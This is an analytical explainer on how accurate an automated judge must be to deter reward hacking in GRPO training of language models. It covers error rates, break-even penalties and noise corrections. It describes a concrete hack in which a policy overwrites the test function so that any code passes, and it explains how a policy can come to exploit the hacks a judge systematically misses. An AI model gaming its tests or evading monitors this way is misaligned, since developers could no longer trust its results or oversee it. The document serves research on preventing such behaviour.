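# How accurate an automated judge must be to suppress reward hacking without harming performance

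## Judges, penalties and the two ways a judge errs

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, where a short program can check an answer against an answer key or run submitted code against tests. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, but the score is only a proxy for doing the task, so a model can learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

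One remedy is to use a second automated system, usually another language model, as a judge. The judge flags responses that look like hacks so that training can penalize or discard them. Judges miss some hacks and flag some honest responses. How many errors of each kind training can tolerate depends partly on how it uses scores to update the model.

The policy is the model being trained, a rollout is one response sampled from it during training, and the checker is the test or program that decides whether a rollout passes.

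### One training step

Most of the experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of rollouts and scores them. It then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far that rollout lies above or below its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

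The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A KL regularisation term keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the policy's starting point.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing every test. If a group of eight rollouts (the experiment sampled sixteen) contains three that pass and five that compile but fail, the passing rollouts earn 3.5 each and the failing ones earn 0.5. The mean reward is 1.625 and the standard deviation is 1.45, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77.

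Only reward differences within the group affect the update. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If just one of the eight passes, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, because the algorithm has no information about which line of code earned the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

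### A program that replaces its own tests

Wong and colleagues left a loophole in their programming environment. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, and the submitted code runs together with the test code. A response can therefore replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name, and any program will pass if the replacement checks nothing.

Such a rollout earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution. If one of the three passing rollouts in the group of eight is a hack, its advantage is also +1.29, so the update makes it more likely, just as it does the two correct solutions. The problems were hard (Qwen3-4B started at a success rate of about 20%), but the hack works on all of them, and without a judge every run on this set ended in hacking.

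A judge's measured errors depend on what researchers count as a hack. Wong and colleagues counted only responses that pass their own tests but fail the real ones. They put responses that overwrite the tests and also solve the problem in a separate category. If a judge flagged all overwriting, some of its flags would therefore count as errors, though another researcher might count them as correct.

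### Where the judge enters

The judge acts after scoring and before the algorithm computes advantages. In the same experiments, the usual judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. Its instructions described the evaluation process and reward hacking in general but did not name the loophole. It returned a score from 0 to 10, and scores past a threshold counted as flags. The experiments also used probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity instead of its text.

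Training can use a flag in two ways. A penalty lowers the flagged rollout's reward, here by 3.0, the same amount as the reward for passing. Screening drops the rollout from the advantage calculation, so its reward has no effect on the update. When the judge correctly flags the hack in the group of eight, the advantages are as follows.

| Rollout | No judge | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
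| The hack | +1.29 | −0.58 | none |
| Each of two honest solutions | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Each of five failed honest attempts | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.63 |

A penalty pushes the policy away from the hack. Screening only withholds the encouragement.

The choice between a penalty and screening matters as much when the judge is wrong. If the judge catches the hack but also flags one of the two honest solutions, a penalty drops that solution to −0.38, the same as the failed attempts, and training discourages correct work. Under screening, the solution is only wasted. A failed honest attempt can end up even lower if it is flagged, because the penalty cuts its reward from 0.5 to −2.5, the lowest in the group.

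Errors also compound. If the judge misses the hack and flags both honest solutions, the hack is the only rollout left with a high reward, and its advantage rises to +2.65 under a penalty or +2.24 under screening, compared with +1.29 with no judge.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 rollouts, of which 200 are hacks. "Honest" here covers every rollout that is not a hack, including failed attempts.

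| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest responses | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Five figures summarise the table:

- The miss rate is the share of hacks that the judge does not flag: 20 of 200, or 10%. Many papers report its complement, recall, here 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of honest responses that the judge flags: 40 of 800, or 5%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 940 of 1,000, or 94%.
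- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 180 of 220, or about 82%.
- J, or Youden's index, is one minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate: 0.85.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis of faulty checkers on J. A judge with J = 1 makes no errors. A judge with J = 0 flags hacks and honest responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. When J is below 0, the judge flags honest responses more often than hacks.

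### Two meanings of "false positive"

Papers on checkers and papers on hack detectors use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. A checker's positive verdict is "correct", so Rad and colleagues, like Gupta and Joshi, call it a false positive when a wrong answer earns the reward. A hack detector's positive verdict is "this is a hack", so Wong and colleagues call it a false positive when the monitor flags an honest response.

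| What goes wrong | Plain name | Papers on checkers | Papers on hack detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad response keeps its reward | Wrong acceptance (by a checker), miss (by a judge) | False positive | False negative |
| A good response loses its reward | Wrong rejection (by a checker), false alarm (by a judge) | False negative | False positive |

Two published false-positive rates can measure opposite errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that checked answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (correct answers rejected). Wong and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3.5% for the Qwen3 235B judge on the programming task, but they count good responses flagged as bad. The judge's miss rate, 32.7%, is the figure comparable to 33.6%. The two systems therefore let through bad responses about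 equally often, though on different tasks, whereas comparing their false-positive rates would make the judge look about ten times better. J is 0.50 for the MATH-500 checker and 0.64 for the judge.

Advice can reverse its meaning in the same way. Gupta and Joshi note that some work recommends putting precision first. For a checker, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so the advice amounts to avoiding wrong acceptances. For a hack detector, the same advice would mean minimising false alarms, which would probably let more hacks through. J avoids this problem because it subtracts both error rates and so has the same value whichever verdict counts as positive.

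The two vocabularies don't match exactly, though. A checker's wrong-rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects, while a judge's false-alarm rate is the share of all honest responses it flags, including failed attempts. A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore doesn't determine how many of the flagged honest responses are correct solutions.

### The same judge at different base rates

Hacks can be very rare before training. In an early version of the programming environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses. Once hacking takes hold, half or more of all rollouts can be hacks. A judge with the same error rates produces very different results at these two points. The table applies the judge from the earlier count, which has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, to 100,000 rollouts.

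| Share of hacks | Hacks flagged | Honest responses flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 81 | 4,996 | 1.6% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 81.8% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.5% |

At the lowest base rate, fewer than 2 flags in 100 are correct. Wong and colleagues used 256 rollouts per training step. At that batch size, the judge would flag about 13 honest responses per step and catch about one hack every five steps. Almost all of its influence on the policy is therefore mistaken at this stage, when the policy should be learning the task. When half of rollouts are hacks, about 95% of flags are correct.

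Accuracy moves the other way and is highest in the row where nearly every flag is wrong, because nearly all the responses there are honest and the judge passes most of them. A judge that never flagged anything would be 99.91% accurate in that row, but its J would be zero.

Accuracy can also mislead when the base rate is fixed. Wong and colleagues tested one probe at three thresholds on the same kind of programming responses, and the published rates imply that a little over a third of these were hacks. The strictest threshold caught 13% of hacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the middle one caught 51% with a rate of 9.6%, and the loosest caught 88% with a rate of 39.7%. From strictest to loosest, accuracy was 67%, 76% and 70%, highest at the middle threshold, while J was 0.12, 0.41 and 0.48, highest at the loosest. Neither measure is enough to determine which threshold is best for training,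 because whether hacking still yields more reward than an honest attempt also depends on the size of the penalty and on the solve rate, the chance that an honest attempt passes the checker.

To predict whether a judge will suppress hacking and how much it will harm performance, a developer needs its miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, along with the share of rollouts that are hacks. A developer can't make either prediction knowing only that the judge is "90% accurate".

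### Random and patterned errors

Even those figures don't show which responses the judge gets wrong. Two older lines of theory are relevant here. One is noisy-label theory, which concerns how an algorithm can learn when some of its training examples are mislabeled. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) showed that learning remains possible under independent random errors as long as these affect less than half of the examples on average.

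Weak supervision uses several cheap labelling sources that make mistakes and whose labels may conflict. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) showed how to estimate each source's accuracy without knowing the true labels. Its simplest model assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the true label.

The assumption that errors are random is harder to defend in reinforcement learning, because the policy's own behaviour determines which examples come next. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of checker error. An error is random if, for a given true label, it does not depend on the prompt or the response, and patterned ("systematic" in the paper) if it does, as when a checker accepts any answer close to the correct number. Random error rates stay constant through training, but patterned error rates can change because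 the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the error.

Two judges can each miss 10% of hacks at the start of training but differ in which hacks they miss. The first misses at random, so every hack has a 90% chance of being flagged. The second misses every hack that has a certain feature and catches all the others. Both produce the same table of counts on a test set. But when the second judge is used in training with a penalty of 3.0, hacks with that feature keep their full reward of 3.5 while all others drop to 0.5, so GRPO makes the unpunished kind more common at each step. The second judge's miss rate can then climb from 10% towards 100% even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

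That outcome is not certain. Gupta and Joshi call a pattern of wrong acceptances exploitable only if the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. A test set collected before training cannot show whether the policy will find that feature later.

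## How accurate a judge must be before hacking stops paying

A penalty discourages hacking only if hacks earn less on average than honest attempts. Wong and colleagues calculated both averages for a judge that is right 90% of the time. Extending their arithmetic to any judge gives a threshold for J that depends on the penalty's size and how often honest attempts succeed.

### The break-even condition

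Let R be the reward for passing the checker, P the penalty for a flag, and s the solve rate. Assume for now that every hack passes the checker and that the judge's errors are random, with rates that stay constant throughout training.

A hack always collects R. The judge catches it with a probability of one minus the miss rate, and then subtracts P:

average reward of a hack = R − (1 − miss rate) × P

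An honest attempt collects R only if it solves the problem, and it loses P whenever the judge raises a false alarm:

average reward of an honest attempt = s × R − false-alarm rate × P

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the lead that hacking has over honest work:

lead of hacking = (1 − s) × R − J × P

The first term is what a hack gains by passing every time instead of some of the time. The second is what the judge takes back. Honest work pays better when the lead is negative, which means

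J > (1 − s) × R / P

Any reward that both kinds of response collect, such as the 0.5 for code that compiles, cancels out.

In the programming environment, R and P are both 3.0, and the policy solved about 35% of problems when hacking broke out, so J must exceed 0.65. If the two error rates are equal, each must stay below 17.5%, which means the judge must be more than 82.5% accurate. The table gives the average rewards at several levels of accuracy, again assuming equal error rates. These rewards include the 0.5 for compiling.

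| Judge's accuracy | J | A hack earns | An honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 82.5% | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.55 |

A judge that guesses at random subtracts an average of 1.5 from the reward for both kinds of response, so hacking keeps the 1.95 lead it has with no judge. At 70% accuracy, hacking still leads by 0.75.

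The row for 90% matches the figures that Wong and colleagues give, 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. They describe the false alarms as penalties on 10% of correct attempts, but an honest attempt earns 1.25 only if the judge also flags 10% of failed attempts. If false alarms occurred only on correct attempts, an honest attempt would earn about 1.45, and 74% accuracy would be enough to break even. The break-even accuracy therefore depends on whether the judge also flags failed attempts, which can't be determined from a single false-alarm rate.

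### Four judges measured against the threshold

Real judges rarely have equal error rates. Wong and colleagues tested four language models as judges on the same set of programming responses before any training. The results below apply the formulas to the judges' measured error rates, with a solve rate of 35% and a penalty of 3.0.

| Judge | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J | A hack earns | An honest attempt earns |
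|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 33.0% | 4.2% | 0.63 | 1.49 | 1.42 |

Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 are both more than 82.5% accurate, yet hacking still earns slightly more reward than honesty under either judge because each misses about a third of hacks. Most of the test responses were honest, so a low false-alarm rate keeps their accuracy high, whereas J weights the two error rates equally. DeepSeek V4 Flash is only slightly more accurate than Qwen3 235B and raises three times as many false alarms, but it clears the threshold comfortably because it catches more hacks.

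### How the penalty and the solve rate move the threshold

The next table gives the accuracy a judge needs to break even when its two error rates are equal. The solve rates of 20%, 38% and 49% are the starting rates on the hard, medium and easy problem sets that Wong and colleagues used, and the three penalties are the ones they tried.

| Solve rate | Penalty 1.5 | Penalty 3.0 | Penalty 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
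| 20% | impossible | 90% | 70% |
| 35% | impossible | 82.5% | 66% |
| 38% | impossible | 81% | 66% |
| 49% | impossible | 76% | 63% |

At a solve rate of 35%, a penalty of 1.5 is too small to deter hacking, however accurate the judge is. Even with a perfect judge, a hack would earn 2.0 and honest work 1.55. For any judge to deter hacking, the penalty must exceed (1 − s) × R, which is 1.95 here. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the lightest penalties did nothing to stop hacking.

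The threshold also falls as the solve rate rises during training. On the hard problems, the policy started with a solve rate of 20%, so J had to exceed 0.80. Only Kimi K2.5 in the earlier table would meet that requirement. Once the solve rate reached 35%, J had to exceed only 0.65. A judge can therefore be too weak at the start and good enough later, provided the policy learns to solve problems before it finds the hack.

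The average solve rate over a problem set hides another difficulty. Suppose the policy solves 70% of one half of the problems and none of the other half, for an average of 35%. With a penalty of 3.0, the judge needs a J of only 0.30 on the first half. On the second half it needs a J above 1, which is impossible, so hacking pays there whatever the judge's accuracy, because honest attempts never succeed. If the policy can tell the two halves apart, its best strategy is to work honestly on the problems it can solve and hack the rest. Raising the penalty to 6.0 lowers the required J on the second half to 0.50.

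### The same condition in the economics of crime

Economists have studied the same trade-off in law enforcement. Becker (1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of spending the time on something else. An offender who gains Y and faces a punishment f with probability p has an expected income of Y − pf. Doubling the punishment while halving the chance of conviction leaves expected income unchanged. Someone indifferent to risk would respond equally to the same percentage change in either, while someone who likes risk would respond more to the chance of conviction and someone who dislikes risk would respond more to the punishment.

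Becker's model punishes only the guilty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, added both kinds of mistake. In their version, a person breaks the law when the gain is larger than

(1 − chance of clearing the guilty − chance of convicting the innocent) × p × f

The term in brackets is J. A judge used in training reads every rollout, so the chance of detection p is 1. The gain from hacking is (1 − s) × R and the fine is P, so the condition becomes the one above. False alarms weaken deterrence exactly as much as misses do. A miss lowers the expected fine for breaking the law, and a false alarm raises the expected fine for obeying it, so either one narrows the gap between the two.

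Under this theory, fines should be large. Polinsky and Shavell's example starts with a fine of $4,000 and a 25% chance of detection. Raising the fine to $10,000 lets the authorities cut detection to 10% and keep the expected fine at $1,000, and catching fewer people costs less. If people are indifferent to risk, the best fine is therefore the largest one possible. The training equivalent would be to keep a mediocre judge and raise the penalty.

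Polinsky and Shavell also give reasons to keep fines below the maximum, and two of them also apply to training. Mistaken fines fall on people who obey the law, who usually far outnumber those who break it. Honest rollouts likewise far outnumber hacks early in training, and a larger penalty makes each false alarm more harmful.

Mistaken fines also discourage people from taking part in a useful activity. A policy can likewise opt out by submitting a program that compiles but does nothing, which earns 0.5. If the judge never flags such programs, an honest attempt earns more only while the false-alarm rate is below s × R / P. At a solve rate of 35%, that limit is 35% with a penalty of 3.0 and 17.5% with a penalty of 6.0. Doubling the penalty halves the J that a judge needs, but also halves this limit. In the coding experiments, 40% of runs with the heaviest penalties, scaled to the monitor's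 score, collapsed into useless answers.

No level of judge accuracy makes screening push the policy away from hacking. A hack that escapes the judge keeps the highest reward in its group, so its advantage is never negative, and a hack that the judge catches has no effect on the update. Unless the judge catches every hack, the average update pushes the policy towards hacking whenever some honest attempts fail. Better screening only slows that push, although the KL term may still limit how far the policy shifts.

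### If the errors are not random or do not stay fixed

The formula's weakest assumption is that the judge's errors are random and unchanging. The judge from the earlier count has a miss rate of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a J of 0.85. With a penalty of 3.0 and a solve rate of 35%, it deters hacks, but it would stop doing so if its miss rate rose above 30%.

When a judge misses some kinds of hack more often than others, hacking can be worthwhile even if the average miss rate is well below 30%. The condition has to hold for the most rewarding hack the policy can find, so the relevant miss rate is the one for the kind of hack the judge catches least often.

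The policy can also learn to avoid false alarms. If the judge tends to flag one style of honest solution, the policy can switch to another and earn more from honest work. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar response to legal mistakes, in which people take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. In training, this response would make the threshold easier to meet, though the policy might abandon a good way of writing code.

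A judge's J before training guarantees little about how the judge will perform during training, as the four judges show. GLM 5.1 started with a slightly lower J than Qwen3 235B, but it lost less of its accuracy during training, and the policy trained with it performed better. Qwen3 235B started close to the break-even threshold, but its accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, leaving it far below that threshold.

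### If some hacks fail

The formula also assumes that every hack passes the checker. In the programming environment, a response can replace the tests and then fail its own replacement. Suppose hacks pass with probability h, and the judge treats failed hacks like honest work and flags them at the false-alarm rate. The condition becomes

J > (1 − s/h) × R / P

If 80% of hacks pass, the threshold for J falls from 0.65 to 0.56, equivalent to an accuracy of 78%. If the judge also flags failed hacks as often as successful ones, the condition becomes J > (h − s) × R / P, which lowers the threshold to 0.45, or 72.5% accuracy. Assuming that every hack works therefore overstates the accuracy needed, at least while the policy's hacks still often fail.

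The second calculation needs a judge that recognises an attempted hack even when it fails, and not every detector does. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, recording separately whether the final code and tests showed a shortcut and whether the shortcut fooled the grader. It measured how often each detector gave a shortcut a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on attempted shortcuts, while those trained on the behaviour itself scored between 0.96 and 0.998. Many of the detectors trained only on successful exploits ranked failed shortcuts as more honest than honest work, so a penalty based on them would let the policy keep practising shortcuts that don't yet work.

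### If rescaling changes the size of the penalty

The break-even condition compares average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages, which it divides by the group's standard deviation. A larger penalty usually increases that standard deviation, so the division cancels part of the increase in the penalty. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes another way to combine several rewards, shows that a pair of rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with rewards of 0 and 2. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.5 and 0.5 for the first pair and −1 and 1 for the second.

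*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts per group, only the sign of the reward difference matters. The threshold for a pair with one hack and one honest attempt can therefore be recalculated exactly by comparing how often each wins. This calculation assumes equal error rates and, as before, a 35% solve rate.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed on raw rewards | Accuracy needed after rescaling in pairs |
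|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 82.5% | 81.4% |
| 6.0 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| 30.0 | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Rescaling hardly matters for the penalties that Wong and colleagues used, but it keeps a very large penalty from making up for a poor judge. Once the penalty exceeds the reward for passing, raising it further doesn't change whether hacking pays, so the required accuracy stays at about 65%.

The same can happen in larger groups, such as a group of sixteen in which fifteen honest attempts fail and one rollout is a hack, with no false alarms. If the judge misses the hack, the hack's advantage is +3.87. If the judge catches it and the penalty is larger than 3.0, the hack's advantage is −3.87, whether the penalty is 4 or 400. The judge must therefore catch more than half of such hacks to make their expected advantage negative, and no penalty can lower that threshold. A penalty of exactly 3.0 gives a caught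 hack the same reward as a failed attempt, so its advantage is zero and hacking is not deterred. Setting the penalty slightly above the reward for passing therefore helps on problems that the policy cannot solve.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the general result that when an extra reward added to the task reward accounts for most of the spread within a group, rescaling cancels the extra reward's coefficient. The exact distortion depends on the mix of responses. When a group is large and contains many responses of each kind, its standard deviation varies little from one sample to the next, so rescaling divides everything by nearly the same number and the original threshold should hold. The formula is a reasonable guide for moderate penalties, but the economists' principle that harsher penalties can make up for less detection has a limit under GRPO that it doesn't have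 in law.

### A guarantee based on the evaluator's accuracy

The break-even condition concerns average error rates. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) prove a stronger kind of result for a different safeguard, MCVL, which works with agents that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. They tested it on small grid worlds and simulated robots, not on language models.

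Each time the agent takes an action, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience (the action, its reward and its outcome) and one without it. An evaluator trained on earlier data then estimates the total reward each copy would collect. MCVL keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose the evaluator's estimate is always within ε of the true value, which is the return under the reward that the designers intended. Three guarantees follow:

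- MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε.
- It never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.
- Any experience it accepts lowers the true return by at most 2ε.

The factor of two is needed because the evaluator may overrate one copy by ε and underrate the other by ε. With ε = 5, suppose the true return is 100 without the experience and 88 with it. The evaluator gives the first copy at least 95 and the second at most 93, so MCVL rejects the experience. If the true return with the experience were 92, the second copy could score as much as 97, and MCVL might accept the hack.

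Opryshko and colleagues also divide ε into its sources. The evaluator adds up predicted rewards over n steps and then uses a single estimate for everything after that. If the reward predictions are off by at most ε_R and the later estimate by at most ε_Q, then

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, ten steps, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Q = 2, the bound on ε is about 1.35, so MCVL is sure to reject only experiences that cost more than 2.7. Looking twenty steps ahead reduces that to about 2.2.

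These guarantees cover patterned errors because ε bounds the worst error on any policy that MCVL compares. They also account for how much damage a hack does, whereas the break-even condition includes only what the hack earns. However, their assumption is much harder to check. A developer can estimate J from a labelled sample, but no sample can establish the largest error over every policy that training might produce. The bound also applies to one decision at a time, so many small losses could in principle add up.

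MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks tested. Without some initial data free of hacks, it did no better than ordinary training. It also can't reject a hack that the evaluator has already learned to rate highly. Discarding suspect experiences worked better than punishing them, but for a reason specific to this method. Stored punishments stopped the temporary copies from learning the hack, so the evaluator had no bad outcome to compare.

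The need for clean data reflects a more general limit on what a monitor can learn from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, the responses and the checker's verdicts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this limit for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They proved that a monitor with only the training record raises the alarm equally often whether or not any accepted answers are wrong, so its J is zero. They also proved that no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking the loss of correct responses. A judge can exceed the break-even threshold only by using information the checker doesn't have, such as its own understanding of the task or a set of audited answers.

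## What random judge errors do to learning

Random errors slow learning even when the judge is accurate enough to deter hacking. The break-even condition determines which kind of response earns more reward, but not how quickly the policy learns from the difference. Noisy-label theory gives a first estimate of the slowdown.

### The price in data

Angluin and Laird considered a learner that has N candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, the learner needs at most

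examples = 2 / (ε² × J²) × ln(2N / δ)

to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of picking a rule that errs on no more than a fraction ε of cases. With equal error rates, J is one minus twice the error rate.

The J² arises because wrong labels make good and bad rules harder to tell apart. Suppose one rule is always right and another is wrong on 10% of cases. With perfect labels, the first rule disagrees with 0% of the labels and the second with 10%. Those figures become 10% and 18% when the labels are 90% accurate, and 30% and 34% when they are 70% accurate. The gap between the rules shrinks in proportion to J, and detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many examples. Compared with perfect labels, the learner needs about 1.6 times as much data at 90% accuracy and about 6 times as much at 70%.

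Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the two error rates differ and changed the training loss to compensate. Their corrected loss combines the loss for the label shown with the loss for the opposite label. If 10% of labels of each kind are wrong, it is

(0.9 × loss for the label shown − 0.1 × loss for the opposite label) / 0.8

Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true label would have given. The correction divides by J, so it fails when J is zero and magnifies chance variation when J is small.

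Wang, Liu and Li (2020) applied the idea to rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They build a matrix of the probabilities that each true reward is observed as each possible reward, then invert it to recover the true rewards on average. For pass/fail rewards, the determinant of this matrix is J, and their bound on the number of samples needed also grows as 1/J².

### Why errors shrink the reward gap by J

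Suppose the checker's verdict is the whole reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A good response earns one minus the wrong-rejection rate on average, and a bad response earns the wrong-acceptance rate. The difference between them is

(1 − wrong-rejection rate) − wrong-acceptance rate = J

With no errors the difference would be 1, so errors shrink it by a factor of J.

A penalty works the same way, which is why the break-even condition contains J × P. With a penalty of 3.0, the 5% false-alarm rate of the judge in the earlier count lowers the expected reward of every rollout by at least 0.15. Subtracting the group mean removes this shared loss.

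However, false alarms cancel only on average. In a group of eight honest rollouts that all solve the problem, every advantage is zero without a judge. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 34% chance of flagging at least one of them. If it flags exactly one, that rollout's advantage is −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. The false alarm is equally likely to hit any of the eight, so these pushes average out to zero over many groups, but each one still moves the policy in an arbitrary direction. The false alarms cancel completely within a group only if the judge flags all eight.

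This extra variance also weakens the useful part of the update, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, calculated by how much. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but skips the division, random errors shrink the average update by exactly J. In GRPO the factor is

J × (standard deviation without errors) / (standard deviation with errors)

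If s is the share of good responses, the variance without errors is s(1 − s). With a wrong-rejection rate r and a wrong-acceptance rate a, it becomes

J² × s(1 − s) + s × r(1 − r) + (1 − s) × a(1 − a)

The next table applies these formulas to three checkers that all have a J of 0.8. It shows how much of the error-free update remains in a large group.

| Share of good responses | 20% wrong rejections only | 10% of each | 20% wrong acceptances only |
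|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 26% | 20% |
| 5% | 89% | 50% | 41% |
| 50% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 41% | 50% | 89% |

J is a good guide when good and bad responses are equally common. Otherwise, the more harmful error is the one that affects the more common kind of response. On hard problems, wrongly accepted failures outnumber the few real successes. The situation is reversed early in training when a judge's verdict on hacking is the whole reward, because perhaps 95% of responses are honest. False alarms then damage the learning signal more than misses do.

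### Speed and end point

Rad and colleagues used the same gap to predict the whole course of training on one prompt. Their model is a mean-field model, which means that it follows the average update and ignores the luck of sampling. If b is the share of bad responses, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

rate of change of b = −η × (J / σ) × [b(1 − b)]²

J / σ is the difference between the average advantages of good and bad responses. One factor of b(1 − b) appears because the policy can learn from a comparison only if it produces both kinds of response. The other appears because a given change in the model moves a probability little when it is close to 0 or 1.

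Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of bad responses rises or falls. The share falls towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and rises until nearly every response is bad if J is negative. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to describe the positive case. However small a positive J is, the share ends up where it would with a perfect checker, and errors only change how fast it gets there.

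The threshold here is zero, which is lower than the break-even threshold. The checker's verdict is the whole reward, so bad responses start with no advantage that the checker must offset.

Rad and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Solving their equation shows that the delay depends on how far training has progressed. The table gives the training time relative to training with a perfect checker, assuming equal error rates.

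| Checker's accuracy | Bad responses fall from 80% to 20% | From 20% to 1% | From 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 7.9 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 7.1 times | 24 times |

The 1/J rule of thumb predicts 1.25 and 2.5 times, which is about right for the first stretch and far too low for the last. With a perfect checker, the rewards in a group become more alike as bad responses become rarer. Their standard deviation shrinks, so dividing by it amplifies the correction of the last few bad responses. Wrong rejections prevent this because good responses keep receiving different rewards.

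As a result, the share of bad responses eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker never rejects a good response, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting that share to a tenth then multiplies the total training time by about 3.2 in the first case and 10 in the second. Wrong acceptances barely slow this final stage. If they are the only errors and J is 0.8, it takes about 1.1 times as long as with a perfect checker.

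That seems to favour checkers that accept too much, but only late in training. In Rad and colleagues' own short training runs, wrong acceptances did slightly more harm than wrong rejections at the same J, as expected from the earlier table for a policy that still fails most problems.

The full model divides good and bad responses into distinct approaches. When J is positive, the most common correct approach replaces the other correct ones, while the bad approaches become equally common. This slows the decline of the bad share, because each bad approach is too rare to receive a strong correction. Random errors change the speed of both processes but not their direction. In the model, training also can't create an approach that the policy never tries, so a prompt that starts with no correct responses never gains any.

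### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a checker's error rates, they can undo the average effect of its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two ways to do this.

The backward correction changes the reward itself, much as Natarajan and colleagues changed the loss:

corrected reward = (observed reward − wrong-acceptance rate) / J

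If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Good responses pass 80% of the time and average exactly 1, while bad responses pass 10% of the time and average 0. The correction also adds variance. At a J of 0.1, the corrected rewards for a pass and a fail would be 10 apart.

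The forward correction reweights the terms of the update and needs only the wrong-rejection rate. If that rate is 20%, a pass can be weighted +0.2 and a fail −0.8. Good responses then average zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8), so the update has no direct effect on them on average. If the checker accepts 10% of bad responses, they average −0.7, so the update makes them less likely and good responses gain the probability they lose. The wrong-acceptance rate changes the size of this effect but not its direction. The forward correction never divides by J, and Cai and colleagues found that it converged faster than the backward correction and stayed stable under heavier noise.

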